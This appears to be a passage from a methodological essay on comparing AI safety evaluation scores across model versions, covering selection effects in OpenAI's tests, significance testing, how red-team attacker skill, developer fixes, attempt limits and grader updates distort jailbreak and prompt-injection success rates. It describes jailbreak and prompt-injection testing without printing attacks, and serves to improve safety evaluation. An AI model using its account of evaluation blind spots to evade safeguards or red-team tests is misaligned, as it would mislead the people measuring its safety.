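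Figures in the October addendum suggest how large the selection effect may be. On the new mental health test, the failure rate fell by about 90%, from 72.7% for the August version of GPT-5 Instant to 7.4% for the October version. On emotional reliance, it fell by about 95%. OpenAI's summary of the same update reports a smaller reduction, of 65–80%, in responses that fall short of its standards. The figures may measure different things, but the reductions on the tests are larger, as selection would produce.

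A more extreme case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). One of its tests is a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), which attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of them and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI notes that low scores are to be expected from the older models. It took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, which guards against an advantage from training on the same attacker's prompts. But the older models are still at a disadvantage, because all the prompts came from attackers told to beat them.

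Removing easy cases can also distort a comparison. OpenAI filtered StrongReject, its jailbreak test at the time, to drop examples that all its models had handled safely. This shrinks the set without changing the number of failures, so the failure rate of every model used in the filtering rises by the same factor. OpenAI probably introduced the filter between the October and November cards, when the failure rate rose about 6-fold for the August GPT-5 Instant and about 4.8-fold for the October version (using a plain average of October's four categories). The filtered test would not count any failures by a later model on the discarded examples.

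### The paired test in the May card

In May, OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test to decide which changes to flag. The test compares two models on the same prompts and excludes every prompt where both passed or both failed. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is equally likely to favor either model. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction.

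Suppose the old model passes 90 out of 100 prompts and the new one passes 82. If nine prompts went from a pass to a fail and one went from a fail to a pass, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 2.1% of the time, so the fall is significant at the 5% level. If twelve prompts went from a pass to a fail and four went the other way, the scores are the same, but the probability is 7.7% and the fall is not significant. For the same difference in scores, the evidence that the new model is worse gets weaker as more prompts change in both directions.

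With GPT-5.3 Instant as the reference model, OpenAI flagged two of the eight categories, gore and sexual content. The gore score fell from 86.7% to 70.3%, and the sexual content score fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. The hate score fell more than the sexual content score, from 90.4% to 82.7%, but OpenAI did not flag it.

The likely reason is the number of prompts. The two hate scores match 47 and 43 passes out of 52. If the set did have 52 prompts, the new model passed only four fewer, and the p-value would be 0.125 even if it passed no prompt that the old model failed. A fall would have to be at least six prompts, or 11.5 points, to be significant. The gore scores of all four models fit a set of 128 prompts, with 17 failures for GPT-5.3 Instant and 38 for GPT-5.5 Instant. With those counts, the p-value would be below 0.01 regardless of how the failures overlap.

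OpenAI describes the unflagged categories as "comparable", but the hate test was too small to show whether its results were comparable.

### Eight chances of a false positive

If a table has eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of no false positives is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The probability of at least one is therefore about 34%, even if there is no drift and the two models are equally safe.

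This figure is an upper bound for the McNemar test, whose true false-positive rate is often below the nominal rate because the test counts whole prompts. For instance, when the models' results differ on ten prompts, the true rate is 2.1%, and eight such tests would produce at least one false positive about 16% of the time.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.6% here. The fall in the gore score would be significant at that level unless the two models failed on almost entirely different prompts. The flag for sexual content is more doubtful, although the original GPT-5.5 Instant again scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in that category when OpenAI tested it in August.

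Correcting for many tests makes real regressions harder to detect in safety work. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI used a 10% significance level for its forecasts of violations in ordinary traffic and stated that it had made no correction. With eight independent categories, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to 57%. Omitting the correction is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, as long as nobody treats a flagged category as a confirmed result.

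### Two sharper breaks

Sometimes OpenAI replaced a whole test. One such test, StrongReject, inserted a known jailbreak into a harmful request and checked the reply. Before the March launch described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced StrongReject with simulated conversations in which an attacker can probe the model and change tactics. It also changed the score from the share of safe replies to the model's worst-case success rate.

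OpenAI ran both tests on two models, so their results can be used to compare the tests. The models' scores were close on the old test, StrongReject, in December: 95.9% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 97.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On the new test, OpenAI describes the improvement from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking as large, so shifting all the old scores by the same amount could not reproduce the new results. OpenAI calls its later results on the new test "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the design.

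The prompt-injection scores hardly drifted. On attacks through email connectors, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 57.5% in December and 56.1% in May, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.7% and 99.2%. But OpenAI took the test attacks from the same data it used for training. It warned that the scores don't show how a model would cope with new attacks, though the May card gives the connector scores without repeating this warning. The 42-point gap between the models in December may exist mostly because the newer one had learned from more examples of this kind. Neither correcting for drift nor re-running the old model can fix that.

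### What OpenAI changed later

The July card has a stronger warning than the earlier ones. OpenAI now says that scores outside the current table are generally not directly comparable with the latest results, because policies, graders and datasets change. The August and September cards repeat this. The warning amounts to a rule of using only concurrent baselines, which is close to Dodd's position on drug trials.

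OpenAI has also worked on the selection problem. In the March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it tried a test in which the new model rewrites the last reply in a broad sample of real conversations from ordinary traffic. By July, it was comparing the new model's simulated results with the old model's, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both. It could not check its forecast for GPT-5.5 against what happened after launch, because the simulation software had changed too much.

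In September, OpenAI dropped the old prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. The main measure became the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its replies. When OpenAI revised several alignment tests later that month, it ran GPT-6 Astra again on the new versions before comparing it with the smaller models in its family.

The models keep changing as well. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a second one for Luna dated 29 October. OpenAI can re-run any version, but outsiders cannot because they do not have the test prompts. To compare GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have to link the May and August tables through GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. On gore, GPT-5.2 Instant's estimated August score is 71.1% when linked through GPT-5.3 Instant and 66.7% when linked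 through GPT-5.5 Instant.

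## Jailbreak tests when the attackers gain skill

Many of OpenAI's tests use stored prompts, which stay the same from run to run, but human attackers get better with practice. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses before real attackers do, learns from every model it breaks, so each new model tends to face a more experienced team. Developers then fix some of the weaknesses, which shifts scores in the opposite direction from the team's added skill.

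### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading companies' models since 2023. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one. A UK government press release called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

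Safeguards probably did improve a lot, but the 40-fold figure reflects several things, including changes in the attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Davies (2025) calls time a rough metric and says that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. If the team had become twice as fast between the two tests, then at its earlier speed it would have needed 14 hours to jailbreak the later model, and the safeguards would have improved about 80-fold.

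The 10-minute figure may exaggerate the improvement, though. The expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack, and the figure excludes the time other people spent finding it. The later model required a new attack. Once that attack becomes public, the next person may need only minutes, unless the developer has fixed the weakness. A new model whose weaknesses nobody has found yet will look safer than it does six months later.

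AISI doesn't name the two models, so they may also come from different developers. Davies gives times of about 30 minutes and 5 hours for recent models from different companies, a tenfold gap that isn't due to progress over time.

Chance also affects the comparison, because it uses only one search per model. If a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any minute of searching, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1 to 1,600.

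### Skill that works on every model

Some of what attackers learn helps them against any model, so comparing a new model with an uncorrected old baseline falsely suggests that the new model is easier to jailbreak. Attackers can gain such skill within a month. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. OpenAI's o3 was added late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

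The step-function adjustment can correct for general skill if that skill shifts the reference and bridge models' results equally. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives an idea of how equal the shifts are. It tested 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The table gives the share of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

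| Model | Random attacks | Expert attacks | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77.0% | +70.7 | × 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46.2% | +44.4 | × 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0 | unknown |

Suppose a red team had improved this much between two periods, and Gemini were the bridge for Grok. Adjusting in points would put Grok's new rate at 50.7%, which is 26 points too low, while adjusting in log-odds would put it at about 76%, a point off. The close match is partly luck, since the ratio of the two odds factors has a sampling error of about a third, but it would be expected if expertise multiplies an attacker's odds by a similar factor on different models. Timm and colleagues also found that the experts mostly did best where the random attacks had already done well, so their skill made attacks on the same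 weak points more effective.

Adjusting the baseline in percentage points causes a false alarm when the bridge model is robust, because a general gain in attacker skill moves that model's score too little. A weaker bridge can have the opposite effect. If Grok were the bridge for Gemini, adjusting in points would give 72.5% instead of 46.2%, and an equally safe new model would look much safer than Gemini.

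Switching to automated attackers can cause the same drift much faster. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker substantially outperformed human red-teamers, so replacing human red-teamers with it would immediately raise the attackers' skill.

### Skill with one model

Attackers also learn the weaknesses of the particular models they practise on. If they practise on the reference model, their success rate rises more against it than against the bridge, which causes a false alarm. Practising on the bridge instead causes false reassurance. Using log-odds doesn't help here, even if the two models started at the same rate, because their rates really did change by different amounts.

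How well practice on one model prepares attackers for others depends on which model they practised on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 attackers made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

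So months of practice on a weak model may not change a robust bridge model's score, while practice on a robust model can raise the scores of nearly all models. Attackers in the competition also learned unevenly. Each model's ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant overall, but for a few models the successes came faster partway through, perhaps because someone found a strategy that worked and then they or others reused it.

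The suggestion from METR's data to choose a bridge of similar ability to the reference model doesn't apply to jailbreaks. Using data from the 2025 competition, AISI found that a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so an older model from the reference model's family, with a similar old success rate, is probably a better choice.

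As with Shade, which Gray Swan trained on earlier Claude models, practice on the reference model favors the new one even in a re-run. Stored attacks are an extreme case. When Dziemian and colleagues reran theirs, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Up to 369 of the 2,679 attacks were included because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were chosen for beating Gemini 3 Pro. This selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 369 had worked again, the older model's rate on the remaining attacks would still have been about 36%. But the 16% rate is weak evidence of how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people trying to break it.

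### Fixes by the developer

Red teams usually tell developers what they find. Davies describes finding and reporting attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, then working with the companies to fix the vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one.

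The regression treats a fix as drift, as it does any other model update. If the developer has fixed the reference but not the bridge, the reference's success rate has fallen, so the corrected baseline is too high for the reference as it now stands, and the new model looks safer by comparison than it is. If the developer has fixed only the bridge, the bridge's success rate has fallen, so the adjustment lowers the baseline and produces a false alarm.

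Fixes can arrive before the evaluator has even finished. The Decoder reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six hours therefore describe a system that users may never have had. (Nor can they be compared with the 7 hours from the earlier test, which concerned biology.)

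Using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, as the bridge avoids this problem because the evaluator can keep an exact copy. But according to AISI, attackers with access to the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals. If every attacker can break the bridge in minutes, the attack success rate has no room to rise as attackers gain skill. The evaluator can avoid that by running the model on their own servers and letting attackers only send it prompts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on every open-weight model succeeded in less than 8.5% of attempts, so the rate had plenty of room to rise.

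### A bridge near the floor

A robust model makes a poor bridge, although evaluators are likely to have robust older models available. Suppose the attackers improve and the new model is exactly as safe as the reference.

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 | Drift in points | Drift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 35% | 15 | 0.77 |
| Bridge | 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| New | not tested | 35% | – | – |

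The bridge's rate was so close to zero that doubling it adds only 2 points, so an adjustment in points corrects the old 20% to 22%. With ϱ at 0.25, the baseline is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 22 = 31.75%, so the new model looks about 3 points less safe than the reference. If the reference is no longer available, ϱ is 1, the baseline is 22%, and the error is 13 points. With 500 independent attempts on each model in each period, the false-alarm rate is about 22% at ϱ = 0.25 and about 99% at ϱ = 1, when it should be 2.5%.

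The two drifts are nearly equal in log-odds. The bridge's odds rose by a factor of 2.04. Applying the same factor to the odds for the old 20% gives a corrected rate of 33.8%, about one percentage point below the true rate.

Adjusting in log-odds gives an imprecise baseline. The bridge had only 10 successes in period 1 and 20 in period 2, out of 500 attempts in each period, so the 95% confidence interval for its drift runs from about −0.06 to 1.48 in log-odds. Applying those limits to the old 20% gives a baseline anywhere from 19% to 52%. The drift in points has a margin of error of only about 2 points, so the adjustment in points looks much more trustworthy even though it is badly wrong.

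If there are new results for the reference, a logistic regression takes most of this uncertainty into account. It weights each group by how much information its results give about the log-odds. Here ϱ falls to about 0.05, so the old results do little harm but also add almost nothing. If the reference has been withdrawn, ϱ is still 1, and the evaluator has only the interval from 19% to 52%.

### A bridge with no successes

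Against the strongest models, every attack in a test often fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. A model with 0 successes in 300 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%.

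A bridge that scored 0 out of 300 in both periods might therefore have risen from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase in its odds, or it might not have changed. An adjustment in percentage points treats this as zero drift and leaves the old 20% unchanged. Without the reference, the false alarm in the example grows to 15 points, the same as with no correction.

Such a bridge drops out of a logistic regression. The drift estimate then comes from the reference's own results, or if nobody has re-run the reference, there is no estimate. Some analysts add half a success and half a failure to every count so that they can take the logarithm. With equal numbers of attempts, the added halves make the drift estimate exactly zero, whether or not the attackers have gained skill.

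For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June 2026, and their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the week of 13 July. They found no universal jailbreaks for any of the four. They tried 1,000 random attacks on each model, so up to about 0.3% of the attacks in that pool could still be universal, and a successor could be several times weaker or stronger than its predecessor without the test showing it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the newer models this way would cost at least $14,000, and adds that this is "not a certificate of safety".

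A clean result also applies only to the attackers who produced it. As Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on both the model and the attack procedure. For example, GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard, in cybersecurity or any other area, yet AISI's experts had found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but the leaderboard also excluded methods that adapt to the model's responses, which are often the most effective against strong safeguards.

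### Why small human samples tempt evaluators to borrow

Measuring the time to a first success, as AISI does, avoids the floor. AISI has eventually broken every system it has tested, so it has always had a time to report. But a single measurement can take an expert a day. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, called manual red teaming expensive and possibly slow, even though its crowdworkers cost far less than AISI's specialists.

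Suppose an evaluator has 400 old attempts on the reference and 400 on the bridge in each period, but can pay for only 40 new attempts on the reference. At a success rate of 35%, the new baseline alone has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The formula for ϱ gives 0.77, and borrowing appears to cut the standard error to about 3.6 points. But with the robust bridge from the example above, an adjustment in points would add a bias of 0.77 × 13, or 10 points, which is larger than the 7.5-point standard error it was meant to reduce.

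The effective sample is even smaller because attempts by the same person are not independent. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers, but about 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. If two of the best attackers leave a small team between test periods, the team's average skill can fall even if no individual's skill has changed.

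Competitions can produce new human data cheaply. The 2025 event paid $171,800 in prizes for 1.8 million attempts, or about 10 cents per attempt, and the later one paid about 15 cents per attempt. These figures exclude the cost of running the platform and the models, and most competitors are not biologists. But an evaluator who can get the reference model into the next competition has much less reason to rely on old results.

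### Assigning attackers at random

The best protection is to have the same pool of people attack the old and new models in the same weeks, with attackers assigned to models at random. General skill then affects both models alike, so the comparison needs no correction for drift.

Random assignment works poorly with very few people. Suppose sixteen attackers, whose skill has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, are split randomly into two groups of eight, and each group attacks one of two equally safe models. The difference in average skill between the groups has a standard error of 0.5, enough for attacks to succeed 35% of the time on one model and about 47% on the other. More attempts per person won't fix this while the groups stay separate, but having everyone attack both models will, because each person's skill then counts equally for both.

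That design has a weakness, because attackers carry attacks from one model to the next. Randomising the order doesn't fully solve this, since attacks that beat a robust model usually work on a weaker one but rarely the other way round. A better plan is to split the scenarios, so that half the attackers try the old model on scenarios 1 to 10 and the new model on 11 to 20, and the other half do the reverse. Attackers can still reuse a general strategy, but not a finished attack on the same scenario.

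Attackers should also not know which model they face, or they may try harder against a famous new release. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, each participant saw the models under random false names and started with an effectively random default. Participants could switch freely, so assignment was not fully random. Hiding the model is harder with experts, who may recognise it from its style or refusals, and impossible when a developer has asked them to test a particular safeguard.

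Even the 2022 study included some non-concurrent results. Anthropic trained two of its four types of model on data from attacks on another type, so some of those attacks must have happened before the newer models existed. The workers who made those early attacks couldn't have been randomly assigned to the newer models at the time.

Random assignment doesn't remove the advantage a new model has because attackers are unfamiliar with it. The evaluator can give everyone some practice on the new model before counting results, or recruit some attackers who have never seen either model. It also helps to record, for each attempt, the attacker's total hours of red teaming and their hours on that particular model. If success rises with total hours, the skill is general, but if it rises mainly with hours on one model, old results for that model are a poor guide to the others. Ganguli and colleagues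 estimated each worker's effectiveness with a regression and found that allowing for it did not significantly change their main results. They could check this only because they had recorded who made each attack.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. If each round replaces all the scenarios and models, nobody will be able to tell whether a lower success rate means safer models or harder scenarios. Keeping two or three older models in every round, including at least one open-weight model that no developer can change, would let later evaluators compare how human attackers did against the same models in different rounds.

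## Attack success rates when the attempt limit or the grader changes

An attack success rate can change even when the models and attackers stay the same. Giving attackers more tries at each goal raises the rate, and a new grader can raise or lower it. These effects are usually larger for some models than for others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare such rates.

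### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). They illustrate conceptual coherence with a drug trial that would be unfair however many patients it recruited, because it compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one.

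A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, but gave them different numbers of attempts. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, succeeded on 31% of prompts with one response each. Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89%. It used 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

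Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The 83% is also weak evidence of danger, because the 160 prompts include harmless ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten prompts about political activities.

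Kaur objects that this critique is mostly qualitative. But when the attempt limit or grader changes, one can calculate how much each model's attack success rate should shift.

### From one try to K tries

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the other tries. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is:

p_K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

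Rearranging and taking logarithms gives log(1 − p_K) = K·log(1 − p). Both sides are negative, so one can change their signs and take logarithms again:

log(−log(1 − p_K)) = log K + log(−log(1 − p))

The *complementary log-log* of p, log(−log(1 − p)), can serve as the link function in the step-function adjustment, in place of points or log-odds. On this scale, going from one try to K tries adds exactly log K to every model's result, whatever its p. The evaluator therefore knows the size of the drift in advance and doesn't need a bridge model.

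On the other scales, the shift depends on where a model starts. The table shows a change from one try to ten.

| Model | One try | Ten tries | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Change in complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 40% | 35 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| Bridge | 20% | 89% | 69 | 3.50 | 2.30 |

If nobody has re-run the reference model, a log-odds adjustment multiplies its old odds by the bridge model's factor of about 33, which gives a baseline of about 64%. A new model as safe as the reference scores 40%, so it looks far safer than it is. Adjusting in percentage points makes the error larger, with a baseline of 74%.

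The error changes direction if the two models' success rates are swapped. With the reference model at 20% and the bridge at 5%, the log-odds adjustment predicts 76% for the reference instead of 89%, which causes a false alarm. Re-running the reference model removes most of the error. In the original example, with 500 independent goals for each model in each period, a logistic regression gives the old results only about a tenth of the weight, so the baseline is only about 2 points too high.

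### When some prompts are harder than others

The formula for K tries applies to a single prompt, but an attack success rate is an average over many prompts. If every prompt has a 10% chance of success on each try, ten tries raise the rate to 65%. If a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 10% however many tries the attacker gets. The one-try rate is 10% in both cases, so no choice of scale could predict both ten-try rates from it.

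Real prompts lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that individual jailbreaking prompts followed the formula, but the average success rate across prompts usually improved much more slowly as the number of tries grew. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how success probability varies between prompts with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. When K is large, the share of goals that resist every try is then proportional to K^(−a), where a is small if many prompts almost never succeed. Making ten times as many tries divides this share by 10^a, so it falls by a similar factor for two models only if their values of a are similar.

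Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect on Llama 2 13B Chat. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most of the 49 settings. But the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

The Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 also depart from the formula. The Decoder gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred. About 21 independent attempts on equally hard prompts would have been enough to reach 63%.

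The browser tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 allow a comparison between models. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. The table gives the results with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. The last column shows how many independent, equally hard attempts would produce the actual result.

| Model | Per attempt | Ten attempts, formula | Ten attempts, actual | Equivalent attempts |
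|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 46% | 14.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 98% | 62.8% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 99% | 78.3% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 99.9% | 76.0% | 2.0 |

Adding log 10 would be a serious mistake for all four models. The per-attempt rates count only attacks that reached the model, which may explain part of the gap. But the four shifts are similar, so a bridge model helps. With Mythos Preview as the bridge, adjusting on the complementary log-log scale misses the other three models' ten-attempt rates by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 9 when adjusting in log-odds and over 23 when adjusting in percentage points.

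Even adjusting on the complementary log-log scale fails in the coding tests from the same card. The automated attacker Shade succeeded against Opus 4.7 2.34% of the time with one attempt and 60.0% with 200, compared with 7.03% and 57.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's rate is three times as high with one attempt, but lower by one scenario out of 40 with 200. With Opus 4.7 as the bridge, the adjustment would predict 94% for Opus 4.8 with 200 attempts. Shade also refines its attacks as it goes, so its attempts aren't independent.

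A better solution is to store the result of every try. If c out of n tries at a goal succeeded, the probability that K tries picked at random from those n include a success is:

1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With one success in ten tries, the result for K = 5 is 50%. Averaging this result over goals gives the attack success rate at any limit up to n. For an attacker that learns from earlier tries, the evaluator should take the first K tries instead of a random selection.

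An evaluator can cut the new model's ten tries to the old limit of one, but can't extend an old single-try result to ten. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting results later is often impossible without very detailed logs, and they had to run their own experiments because the stored data were not enough. Comparing at the lower limit is fair to both models, but it may hide how they would do against a persistent attacker, and the two Opus models' coding results show how much that can matter.

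### How a new grader moves each rate

Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of attacks that really succeed. A grader's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes, which is a different thing from a false positive in the comparison of two models. With one try per goal, the expected attack success rate is:

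expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a new grader changes the TPR by ΔTPR and the FPR by ΔFPR, a model's expected rate changes by:

ΔTPR × α + ΔFPR × (1 − α)

A grader update shifts every model's measured attack success rate equally only if it changes the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) by the same amount. Updates are normally meant to raise the TPR or lower the FPR. For example, an update might lower the FPR from 0.10 to 0.02 and leave the TPR at 0.9.

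| Model | True rate | Old grader | New grader | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5% | 14.0% | 6.4% | −7.6 |
| Reference | 50% | 50.0% | 46.0% | −4.0 |

The more robust model's attack success rate falls further because more attacks on it had failed, so the old grader had more failures to miscount as successes. If the evaluator has no new score for the reference model, adjusting in points puts its baseline at 42.4%, which is 3.6 points too low, so an equally safe new model triggers a false alarm. Adjusting in log-odds gives 29.6%, a much larger error. Log-odds did better than points in the example with ten tries, so neither scale suits an evaluator who changes both the attempt limit and the grader.

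The formula does suggest one way to compare the old and new rates. Each expected rate is a straight-line function of α, so the new rates are a straight-line function of the old ones. In this example, the new rate is 1.1 times the old rate minus 9 points. Two bridge models with very different scores would be enough to estimate that line, as long as the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model.

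### Graders that misjudge some models more than others

A grader's error rates often differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader judges 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore little guide to whether its error rates are the same for two models.

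This example is hypothetical, but the researchers also cite a real case from a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a rule-based grader, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If Sonnet had been the bridge, its 4-point drop would have lowered Haiku's baseline from 24% to 20%, even though Haiku's measured rate under the new grader was 64%.

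*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time, one grader correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and about 58% of a larger Gemma model's answers. People labeled only outputs that another grader had already called harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. The graders would look better on a full set of outputs, but their accuracy varied between models and attacks, so it is still risky to assume one error rate for all.

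Grader errors matter more as the attempt limit rises. If a model never complies and the grader wrongly flags one failed attempt in a thousand as a success, the measured attack success rate is about 1% with ten attempts per goal and 18% with 200, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found such an effect with Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

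### What happens when graders are updated

Recent studies have measured the effect of a grader update by scoring the same outputs with the old and new versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced the grader Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the proposals, prompts and threshold fixed. The update changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. These were not safety tests, but safety evaluators take the same risk when they let a grading model upgrade automatically.

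Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded stored runs from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An update had changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Under the new criteria, 77 of 800 runs got a different result, with some passes becoming failures and some failures becoming passes. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking. The developers clearly announced an update to the banking tasks, and it only turned failures into passes, but it still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

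Safety benchmarks have had similar corrections. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it and Gray Swan fixed grading problems in a prompt-injection benchmark, and warns that the figures may differ from those in earlier cards.

An evaluator may not know that the grader has changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that some companies' model names can refer to different versions over time. To detect such changes, the researchers had every grader score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end. They found no hidden change in one grader, Claude Sonnet 4, during the first part of the study, but the provider withdrew access to it before the second part. A safety evaluator could run a similar check with a few dozen stored attack transcripts.

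### Re-grading stored transcripts

If the evaluator has kept the old transcripts, the simplest remedy is to rescore them all with the new grader. Like METR's refitting of its curves, this needs no bridge model and no new runs of the reference model, and it works even if the old grader is no longer available. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a robot-safety leaderboard, recommends logging every safety check in every run so that a revised grader can score old runs immediately.

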